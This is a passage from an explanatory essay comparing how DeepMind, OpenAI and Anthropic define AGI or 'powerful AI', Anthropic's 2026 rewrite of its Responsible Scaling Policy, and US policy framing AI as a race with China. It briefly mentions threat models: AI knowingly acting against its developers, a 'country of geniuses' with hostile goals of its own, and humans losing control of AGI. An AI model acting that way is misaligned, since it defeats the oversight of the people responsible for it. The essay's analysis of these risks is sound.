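| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, a machine is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. A general system is rated at the highest level that it meets or exceeds on most tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1, which they called "Emerging AGI". That name could easily make a reader think AGI had arrived.

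They also used the grid to sort other people's definitions. They placed Agüera y Arcas's view, that AGI came with the early chatbots, at Level 1. Legg's own 2008 definition, a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, fit Level 2, and OpenAI's fit Level 4.

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks would determine a system's place on the grid, because they thought the job too complex and wanted other institutions and disciplines to take part. They also hesitated to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100 percent. This leaves "most tasks" almost as vague as "most economically valuable work". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) noted that systems from around 2024 ranked only as Emerging AGI. They also objected, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026)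 reports, that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they proposed five grades of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

### The level DeepMind's safety plan assumes

In April 2025 Google DeepMind used the grid to plan its safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) planned for Level 4, which they renamed from "Virtuoso AGI" to "Exceptional AGI". A system at this level does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on "a wide range of non-physical tasks". They chose Level 4 partly as an illustration, because they did not think anyone could say at which level each danger would appear. They left superintelligence for later work, although they saw nothing that would stop AI progress at the human level.

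This standard is about where Morris and colleagues had placed OpenAI's definition, and it falls well short of Hassabis's. If 10,000 people work as physicists, roughly 100 of them are at or above the 99th percentile. A machine as good as those 100 would be at Level 4 in physics, yet few of those physicists will ever produce anything like relativity. The standard also requires only "a wide range" of tasks rather than "all", and it leaves out the athletic ability that Hassabis includes.

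The lower level makes sense for a safety plan, because a machine could do enormous damage without Einstein's abilities. Shah and colleagues were mainly concerned with people misusing AI and with AI knowingly acting against its developers' intentions. They thought powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured protections that developers could quickly add to existing methods. They also assumed that abilities would not jump suddenly as developers gradually added computing power and research, so developers could test each protection on weaker systems first. If that assumption is right, there may be no obvious moment when AGI arrives.

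### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Google DeepMind researchers returned to the missing test in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divided general intelligence into ten faculties, drawing on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

1. Perception: taking in images, sounds and text.
2. Generation: producing text, speech and actions, including the movements of a body or robot.
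3. Attention: concentrating on what matters and ignoring distractions.
4. Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
5. Memory: storing information and retrieving it later.
6. Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
7. Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking and keeping a check on it.
8. Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

The other two are composite, meaning they combine several of the basic ones. They are problem solving in a particular field and social cognition, which is understanding social situations and responding appropriately. The researchers offer the list as a hypothesis and expect to revise it.

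Like the 2023 grid, the list covers what a system can do, not how it does it. A model that remembers by writing notes to itself, as Brockman described, could score as well on memory as one that remembers another way. But Burnell and colleagues also want systems to keep what they learn after training, an ability Altman said GPT-5 lacked.

They propose to measure a system in three stages:

1. Testers give it many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and at varied levels of difficulty. They keep the tasks private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party audits the tasks and the results.
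2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

The second stage would use a sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, in proportions that match the wider population. This is a big change from 2023, when the comparison was with skilled adults. If 1 adult in 500 is a chemist, a system no better than a mediocre chemist could outperform more than 99 percent of the sample on a chemistry problem. Morris and colleagues would have put the same system below the 50th percentile. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will include the full range of human ability, and say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

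Another difficulty is that tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including its harness (the software around the model), because that is what people use. They admit that this is like giving someone a calculator and concluding that the person has become more intelligent. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. They would give the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still wouldn't measure memory.

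Creativity, which matters most to Hassabis, is not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues thought it too hard to isolate and judge objectively, so they cover only abilities that contribute to it, such as producing many different ideas. A system could therefore get an excellent profile without having an idea as original as Einstein's.

They published three hypothetical profiles but no scores for any real system. They found too few good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the best existing tests were public, so models might have seen the answers. The next day, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, with results due on June 1, 2026. These five faculties make up half of the profile, so the competition would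 not produce new tests for the other half.

### An invented profile

The following scores are invented. Each is the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms.

| Faculty | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 62 | 55 |
| Generation | 97 | 55 |
| Attention | 71 | 55 |
| Learning | 18 | 55 |
| Memory | 99 | 55 |
| Reasoning | 96 | 55 |
| Metacognition | 34 | 55 |
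| Executive functions | 41 | 55 |
| Problem solving | 95 | 55 |
| Social cognition | 77 | 55 |
| Average | 69 | 55 |

The uneven system has the higher average and scores higher on seven of the ten faculties. If AGI means beating the median person on average, or on most faculties, both systems are AGI. If it means beating the median person on every faculty, only the even system qualifies, although most employers would probably find it less useful than the uneven one. If it means reaching the 99th percentile on every faculty, neither comes close.

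Burnell and colleagues lean towards the strict answer. They write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so the uneven system would fail. But that system's score of 18 for learning means it learns better than 18 in every 100 educated adults, and most people would agree that those 18 have general intelligence.

Most people would fail the strict test too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher, but probably still small.

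A profile can still be more useful than a verdict. Someone who wants a contract analysed might happily use the uneven system, while someone who wants to leave it in charge of an office for a month should worry about its planning and slow learning. But the profile doesn't settle who has reached AGI first, because that requires a rule about which scores are enough, and Burnell and colleagues don't supply one.

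### What has stayed fixed since 2010

"My definition of AGI has never changed," Hassabis said in New Delhi, according to Asia Business Daily. His account of DeepMind's early years supports this. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), he recalled that the business plan in 2010 was to "solve intelligence", by which "we meant build AGI", and then use it to solve everything else. He had studied neuroscience partly to find ideas for algorithms. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hassabis was more impressed by Kasparov, whose brain also let him speak five languages and drive a car.

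These are recollections from 2026, but Legg's 2008 definition also measures machines against people, so the yardstick is old. It is less clear how high a standard Hassabis set in 2010. Legg asked for what people can typically do, while Hassabis now asks for what hardly anyone can do. Google DeepMind's researchers have also used other standards.

| Source | Compared with | Range | Physical ability |
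|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Not required |
| Shah and colleagues | The 99th percentile of skilled adults | A wide range of tasks | Left out |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a secondary education | Ten faculties | Motor control included |
| Hassabis | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes | Everything | Required |

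Hassabis has changed his expectations about AGI more than his definition of it. He told the Stanford audience that the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well machines could learn language from the internet, without acting in the world through robots or simulations. That made AI a commercial product early and ended his hope of building AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. By October 2026, he had also shortened his forecast to two or three years while keeping the same standard for AGI, as 程 reports.

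Critics could object that a demanding definition of AGI suits a company that wasn't the first to declare it. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on August 5, 2026, and became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, says the move followed model delays and a string of high-profile exits. Four weeks later, Brockman announced the "AGI era", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treats as marketing. If AGI must match Einstein, OpenAI's announcement doesn't count and Google hasn't lost the race. Hassabis has used the definition against competitors before. At Davos, as OpenAI was preparing to put adverts in ChatGPT, he asked why companies that thought AGI was close would bother with advertising.

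Self-interest probably explains some of Hassabis's emphasis, but not the choice of yardstick. DeepMind's founders were already using it when OpenAI's founders still feared that DeepMind would win, and a leader would have gained more from a lower standard. Hassabis also hasn't used the high standard to make AGI seem remote. *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026) reports that he called AGI "close at hand" when he gave up the chief executive's job, though saying so may also have reassured Google's staff and investors.

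A more lasting problem is that Google DeepMind can change its own measurements. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, argues that the 2023 grid makes the criteria for AGI harder to change, because a company would have to revise a whole series of published levels rather than a single threshold. But the choice of tests, the certification of results and any later revision remain tied to the company. The independent audits that Burnell and colleagues propose would help with the first two if Google DeepMind adopts them, but the company would still decide which profile to call AGI.

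## Anthropic: "powerful AI" in place of AGI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, he calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". Anthropic builds the same kind of model as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the new name matters only if it changes the company's goal or how it pursues it.

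### What Amodei dislikes about the word

Amodei is blunter in interviews. In one that The Singju Post transcribed, he called the terms AGI and superintelligence "totally meaningless" and said they sounded like marketing, "designed to activate people's dopamine". He complained about company leaders who announce that they have achieved AGI and are moving on to superintelligence. Altman had written something close to that in January 2025.

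Amodei also thinks the term "AGI" implies a sudden event, which he doesn't expect. Schacht, paraphrasing another interview on his blog, reports that Amodei compared AI to computers in 1995. Chips were getting steadily faster, and people could reasonably say that supercomputers would one day sequence the genome, but there was no point at which ordinary computers became supercomputers. Amodei expects AI to improve in the same way. He believes in AGI if it means that AI keeps getting better until it is smarter than people and then continues to improve, but he considers it a buzzword if it means a discrete thing.

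Amodei's comparison is right about the word "supercomputer" but less helpful about the genome. Computers improved smoothly, but at some point they became able to handle a whole human genome. A vague category can contain definite milestones, and he went on to describe one.

### The six properties

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models, though it might consist of several models working together. It would have six properties:

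1. Intelligence: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. Interfaces: it can use everything that a person working remotely uses, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable people.
3. Autonomy: it can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, asking questions when it needs to, as a good employee would.
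4. Physical reach: it has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Copies and speed: the computing power that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. Cooperation: the copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, perhaps with groups of them specialising.

Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The first four properties describe the geniuses, and the last two make them a country. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as 10 million people. At 100 times human speed, they would do as much as 100 million people.

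In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition and gave the country a population of 50 million. Each citizen would be far more capable than any Nobel laureate and would think ten times as fast as a human. He asked readers to imagine advising a government on national security when such a country appeared. It might have hostile goals of its own, or it might obey anyone, including terrorists or a dictator.

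Such a country would get less done than the arithmetic implies, as Amodei argued in 2024. A biologist who can design an experiment in a minute must still wait for the cells to grow, and a drug must still go through clinical trials. He therefore rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days, and discussed what it might achieve over the following five to ten years.

Neither OpenAI's Charter nor Hassabis's test includes anything like the fifth property. Suppose a company trained a model with the first four but had only enough chips to run 1,000 copies. The model could still outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it would not yet be powerful AI. A shortage of chips could therefore delay Amodei's milestone without affecting OpenAI's. Amodei otherwise asks for less than Hassabis, since he doesn't require an athlete's control of a body or a new theory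 of physics. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* says that others might call his powerful AI artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence. The second label is understandable, because a machine better than Nobel laureates in most fields is well above the ordinary human level.

### Whether the new name removes the threshold

A list of properties makes it easier to describe partial progress. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short online journal notice of the second essay, condenses the list to five properties and suggests using them as a checklist. It rates superhuman speed as achieved in some areas and the use of digital tools as well under way, but finds significant obstacles to the other three. Such ratings go out of date quickly, but anyone can revise one without declaring whether powerful AI has arrived. Amodei also makes the arrival less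 dramatic by emphasizing that experiments and clinical trials are slow.

On the other hand, Amodei himself has treated powerful AI as a particular point on a curve. He called it "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting" and has given it dates, writing in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 and in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away. Schacht, who admired the supercomputer comparison, noticed that Amodei had then given one of the best descriptions he had read of "an almost discrete point".

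Other people also treat powerful AI as a point to be reached. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei strongly believed we would face the country of geniuses "within a year or two". He had written that there was a decent chance of this in that time and a very strong chance within the next few years. Fortune (2026) kept more of his caution, writing that powerful AI "may" come that soon. For his 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used "AGI" in some chapter titles and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in another, apparently for much the same thing.

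The case that powerful AI is still a threshold is stronger, because smooth progress can still cross one. A child grows gradually but passes 150 centimetres on a particular day. Amodei's definition is more specific than most definitions of AGI, and anyone who wants a finish line could use it. But it doesn't include a way to measure whether a model has reached it. "Most relevant fields" is as vague as "most economically valuable work", and Amodei doesn't explain how to compare a model with a Nobel laureate.

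Anthropic has struggled with a much more modest comparison, even though it involves the company's own employees doing work it knows well. Under its safety policy, Anthropic assessed whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

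Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, objects to the term for a different reason. She told CNBC that AGI had once been a useful way of asking when AI would match a human. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports her saying that by some definitions it already has, with programming as the clearest example. But Claude still can't do many things that people can. Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated* reports her conclusion that the concept was perhaps "not wrong, but just outdated".

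Her objection is more damaging than her brother's. If machines overtake people at programming in one year and at something else five years later, even careful measurement can't give a single date for when AI matches "a human". "Powerful AI" has the same problem, because its first property combines biology, programming and novel-writing, and a model could pass the Nobel standard in each at a different time.

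### Why Anthropic competes at all

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then started a company that competes with it. To justify this, Dario Amodei first argues that nobody can prevent the technology. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote in January 2026. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that the method is simple, the money is enormous, and authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped.

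In 2024 Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI seemed inevitable, but that "the risks are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood". He and his colleagues think a company must stay near the front to influence how safely AI is developed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if responsible developers paused while others went ahead, they would "lose their ability to do safety research", and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

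Anthropic calls the intended effect a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic (2026) offers some evidence for it. Anthropic released its first safety policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

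The obvious objection is that Anthropic has added another competitor to the race. Its models give OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry and a way to justify their speed. Altman used the same reasoning about Google in 2015, and Musk now thinks that the founding of both companies sped up the race. Quartz read the 2026 essay by Amodei, who heads one of the competing companies, as conceding that "nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down".

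Anthropic's reply depends on whether others would have built the same systems nearly as soon. If so, Anthropic has brought the danger forward only slightly, and its influence on their safeguards could easily outweigh that. As an illustration, suppose a careless competitor creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe on its own, and Anthropic's participation adds 1 percentage point, either through its own models or by making the competitor hurry. Leaving would remove that 1 point, so staying would do more good only if Anthropic's research, example and lobbying reduced the total risk by more than 1 point.

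Nobody knows how much Anthropic has improved safety practices at other companies or how much it has sped up their work. The spread of safety policies is the documented part of its influence, but some of that might have happened anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) credits the basic framework to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and mentions voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Anthropic kept its first chatbot from the public in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, which supports the view that others would have gone ahead regardless. But that was one product in one year, and it is little evidence of how much a strong third competitor has sped up the others since.

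### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

The best evidence that Anthropic would behave differently from its competitors was its Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023 the company presented this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The version in force from May 2025 worked in steps:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon.
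2. If it could not show that a model was safely below a danger level, it had to apply a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model.
3. If it could not apply them at once, it had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance.
4. If those failed too, it had to withdraw the model from use or, when the problem was security, delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

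On February 24, 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | No training or deployment without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Follow a company plan whatever others do, and recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| Stricter measures for future models | Required of Anthropic, though largely undefined | Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
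| Delay | Required when safeguards are not ready | Promised in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safety goals | Conditions for going ahead | Public goals in a "roadmap", which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model comes out | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic gave up the rule that it would stop if it couldn't make a more dangerous model safe enough. It promised to maintain or improve the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025. In its new risk reports, it must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

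Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its own announcement, the company put more weight on other problems. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger level. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Washington had turned against regulation. A company might also be unable to build some future safeguards alone; the research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

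These explanations are compatible. If Anthropic could not build the strictest safeguards alone, the old policy could eventually have forced it to stop, and it thinks stopping alone would do no good because of competition. But Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It changed its rule because it expected its competitors to behave badly. This resembles Gubrud's account of how an arms race starts, in which each side acts on what it fears the others might do.

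Whether Anthropic broke a promise is harder to settle. Its new policy describes the old one as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. But a footnote in the 2025 version had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger level without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, stresses that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments in such a case. A reader replied in the comments that the promise to delay described in an earlier essay on such commitments would be odd if it silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

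The footnote helps Anthropic less than its defenders suggest. It allowed an exception once a competitor had become a serious danger or was about to, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic didn't rely on the footnote when it announced the change. It used its general power to amend the policy, which was also public. Outsiders had understood the commitment more simply. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West said of models Anthropic couldn't control: "They would stop building them." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include its promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

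GovAI, which researches AI governance, is more sympathetic in its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the influence that Anthropic cites as its reason for competing will have lowered other companies' standards.

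Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay now depend heavily on its competitors. Both concern highly capable models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress into one. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

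If Anthropic and two competitors were within a month of each other and one competitor had poor safeguards, neither of Anthropic's promises would apply, because it would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. OpenAI's Charter has a similar gap, since OpenAI offers to stop only for a careful rival that is close to success. Neither company has promised to slow down in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

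Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In a close race, Anthropic's leaders would now decide at the time whether to make a pause that the 2025 policy would have required.

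## The case for winning the race

Anthropic's leaders say they compete because stopping alone would do no good. Many people in Washington go further and argue that slowing down would do harm, because a rival, nearly always China, would then build AGI first. Their argument has five premises:

1. AGI is near, probably within a few years.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting lead in military and economic power.
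3. A rival is trying to build it too, or could start at any time.
4. The world would be worse off if the rival won.
5. Going faster makes the rival's victory less likely, and this benefit outweighs the extra danger of hurrying.

If all five are true, the United States and its companies should go faster. Supporters often leave the fifth unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Someone could accept the other four and still think that hurrying wouldn't change who arrives first, or that it would make a disastrous accident too likely.

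The first three premises are factual, though two are forecasts. The fourth is mainly a value judgement in favour of democratic government, along with a prediction about how each government would use AGI. The fifth combines factual claims about how much speed helps and how much danger it adds with a value judgement about how to weigh a rival's victory against a catastrophe.

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to race, because they may differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose that at a careful pace the United States has a 60 percent chance of arriving first and there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, whoever is ahead, and that hurrying raises these to 75 and 10 percent. Count an American victory as 100 points, a Chinese victory as 40 and a catastrophe as zero. Hurrying then averages 76.5 points and the careful pace 72.2. If a Chinese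 victory counts as 80, the careful pace scores higher, with 87.4 points to 85.5.

### What supports the premises

Most of the evidence that AGI is near comes from the companies. Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public summary, Anthropic was firmer and said it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In 2026 Amodei still estimated that powerful AI was a year or two away, so the predicted date has slipped a little. But the argument doesn't depend on an exact date, because even a modest chance of AGI within a few years could justify preparing for it if the prize is big enough.

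Amodei makes the most vivid case for a lasting lead in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay. He imagines a country of geniuses with 100 million inhabitants, twice the number he gave in January. He assigns 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Researchers call a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage, because its holder could dominate every rival.

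Supporters don't have to prove that China is already racing. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China is. On this reasoning, the chance that a rival might catch up is reason enough to race, much as Gubrud's states would arm because none could rule out another's lead. This makes the premise more robust but also hard to disprove, since a lack of evidence for a Chinese project could mean the project is secret.

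None of this shows that the United States must build faster, because a country can also extend its lead by slowing its rival. Suppose America is on course to build AGI in three years and China in four. If America speeds up by six months, its lead grows from 12 months to 18. If a chip shortage instead delays China by six months, the lead also grows to 18 months, but American companies lose no time for safety work. People who accept the first four premises can therefore want quite different policies.

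### From a lead in chips to a race for AGI

American policy began with chips. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said nothing about AGI. The goal also has no end point, because no generation of chips would mean that America had won.

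Three weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". A Commerce Department official quoted by Digitimes also mentioned China's surveillance of its own citizens. These stated targets were fairly narrow, but CSIS, a Washington research institute, thought the rules were meant to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's progress. Because the same chips train chatbots and military systems, a rule aimed at one also affects the other.

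AGI became an explicit goal in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commission, on which Kuiken sits, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that moves government orders ahead of other customers'.

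The commission took winning to mean acquiring AGI first, but its definition of AGI sets two different standards. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equalled people would not meet the second standard, which is close to superintelligence.

The chapter's main findings on AI also give little support to such a large programme. They cover chips, computing power, models and data, and put the United States ahead in the first three. They include nothing about AGI or any Chinese attempt to build it. The United States could be leading a race, and might sensibly spend money to stay ahead, but the findings don't show why that would require a Manhattan Project.

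When Axios asked whether people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He acknowledged risks to confront along the way. But his comparison depends on whoever builds AGI being able to control it, which is what Axios had asked about. If an American project lost control of its system, the fact that a democracy had funded it would make little difference.

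### What the three companies asked for

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and his officials asked the public for ideas for an action plan. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all supported American leadership in their replies. But Meyer (2025) noted in Fortune that the big AI companies "don't all want the same things".

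Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, appealed to the race most directly. He wrote that American AI was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) referred to a "global AI competition" and mentioned AGI once. Anthropic used its own term, "powerful AI".

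| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Strict controls on China, but easier access for many more countries | "Balanced" controls that don't burden American cloud companies unduly | Tighter controls, including on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China |
| Regulation | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and protection from state laws | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models, with voluntary tests | Government capacity to test models, and compulsory tests if evidence shows serious risks |
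| Building faster | New power lines, quicker permits and access to copyrighted training data | More electricity, research funding and access to copyrighted data | 50 extra gigawatts of electricity for AI by 2027 |

The companies differed most on chips. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 had sorted countries into three tiers according to how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but put more countries in the top one, so that the world would build on American technology. Google thought the rule might undermine competitiveness. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule. Buyers in second-tier countries could order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would exploit this.

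Each company had commercial reasons to want the policies it said national security required. Google sells cloud computing abroad, and OpenAI needs text to train its models. Tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and Anthropic also asked for tests that might apply to its own models.

Lehane extended the race argument to copyright. He argued that if Chinese developers could train on everything while American companies lost the legal defence of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He was treating a single input as decisive, although his own list of China's advantages also includes energy, technical talent and state money, and the commission found that America led in chips and computing power. Losing access to copyrighted text could hurt American developers, but he didn't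 estimate how much.

OpenAI (2025) also toned down the goal for general readers. In the filing, it promised people the freedom to benefit from "AGI", but in the public summary it changed "AGI" to "AI as it advances".

### A race for the world's standards

The government responded on July 23, 2025, with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which proposes more than 90 federal actions, by Hujber's count. The plan, whose cover carries the words "Winning the Race", says the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, but it never mentions AGI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable", MeriTalk reported.

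The plan defines the prize as the world's largest AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and applications that other countries use. It says whoever has this ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and collect the economic and military benefits. The plan compares this contest to the space race, which had an obvious finish once astronauts had landed on the Moon. A contest for market share has no such finish, because shares can rise and fall for decades.

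This different prize explains policies that would be strange in a race to build AGI. The plan encourages American companies to release open models, which anyone, including Chinese developers, can download and modify. Giving away a model does little to preserve a lead in capability, but it helps make other countries depend on American technology. The plan also proposes selling allies complete packages of hardware, models and software, and says slow adoption by large organisations is the main limit on AI's benefits.

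Other parts of the plan are closer to the commission's view. It would deny adversaries advanced chips, explore using location checks to find smuggled ones, and extend controls to components of chip-making machines. It also calls for research into why models behave as they do and tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it clearly treats safety work as compatible with winning.

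The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. It cited an analyst at Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, who called it an "AI arms race". People who agree on that phrase may have different races in mind, because the company that wins the most customers may not be the one that builds AGI.

### The fight over state laws

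Politicians also cited the race to argue against regulation at home. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The White House pursued a weaker version in its action plan three weeks later. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and to limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws", without defining them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

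Lehane had made the companies' case that March. He counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year and pointed out that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He is right that a rule binding only one competitor puts it at a disadvantage, but the same is true of a federal safety law, so that disadvantage alone isn't enough to decide which rules are worth having. The number of bills also doesn't measure how much time companies would lose, since most bills never become law and many have nothing to do with training frontier models.

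Anthropic shared OpenAI's belief in the race but drew a different conclusion. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it welcomed faster construction of data centres but wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. According to Amodei, the company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

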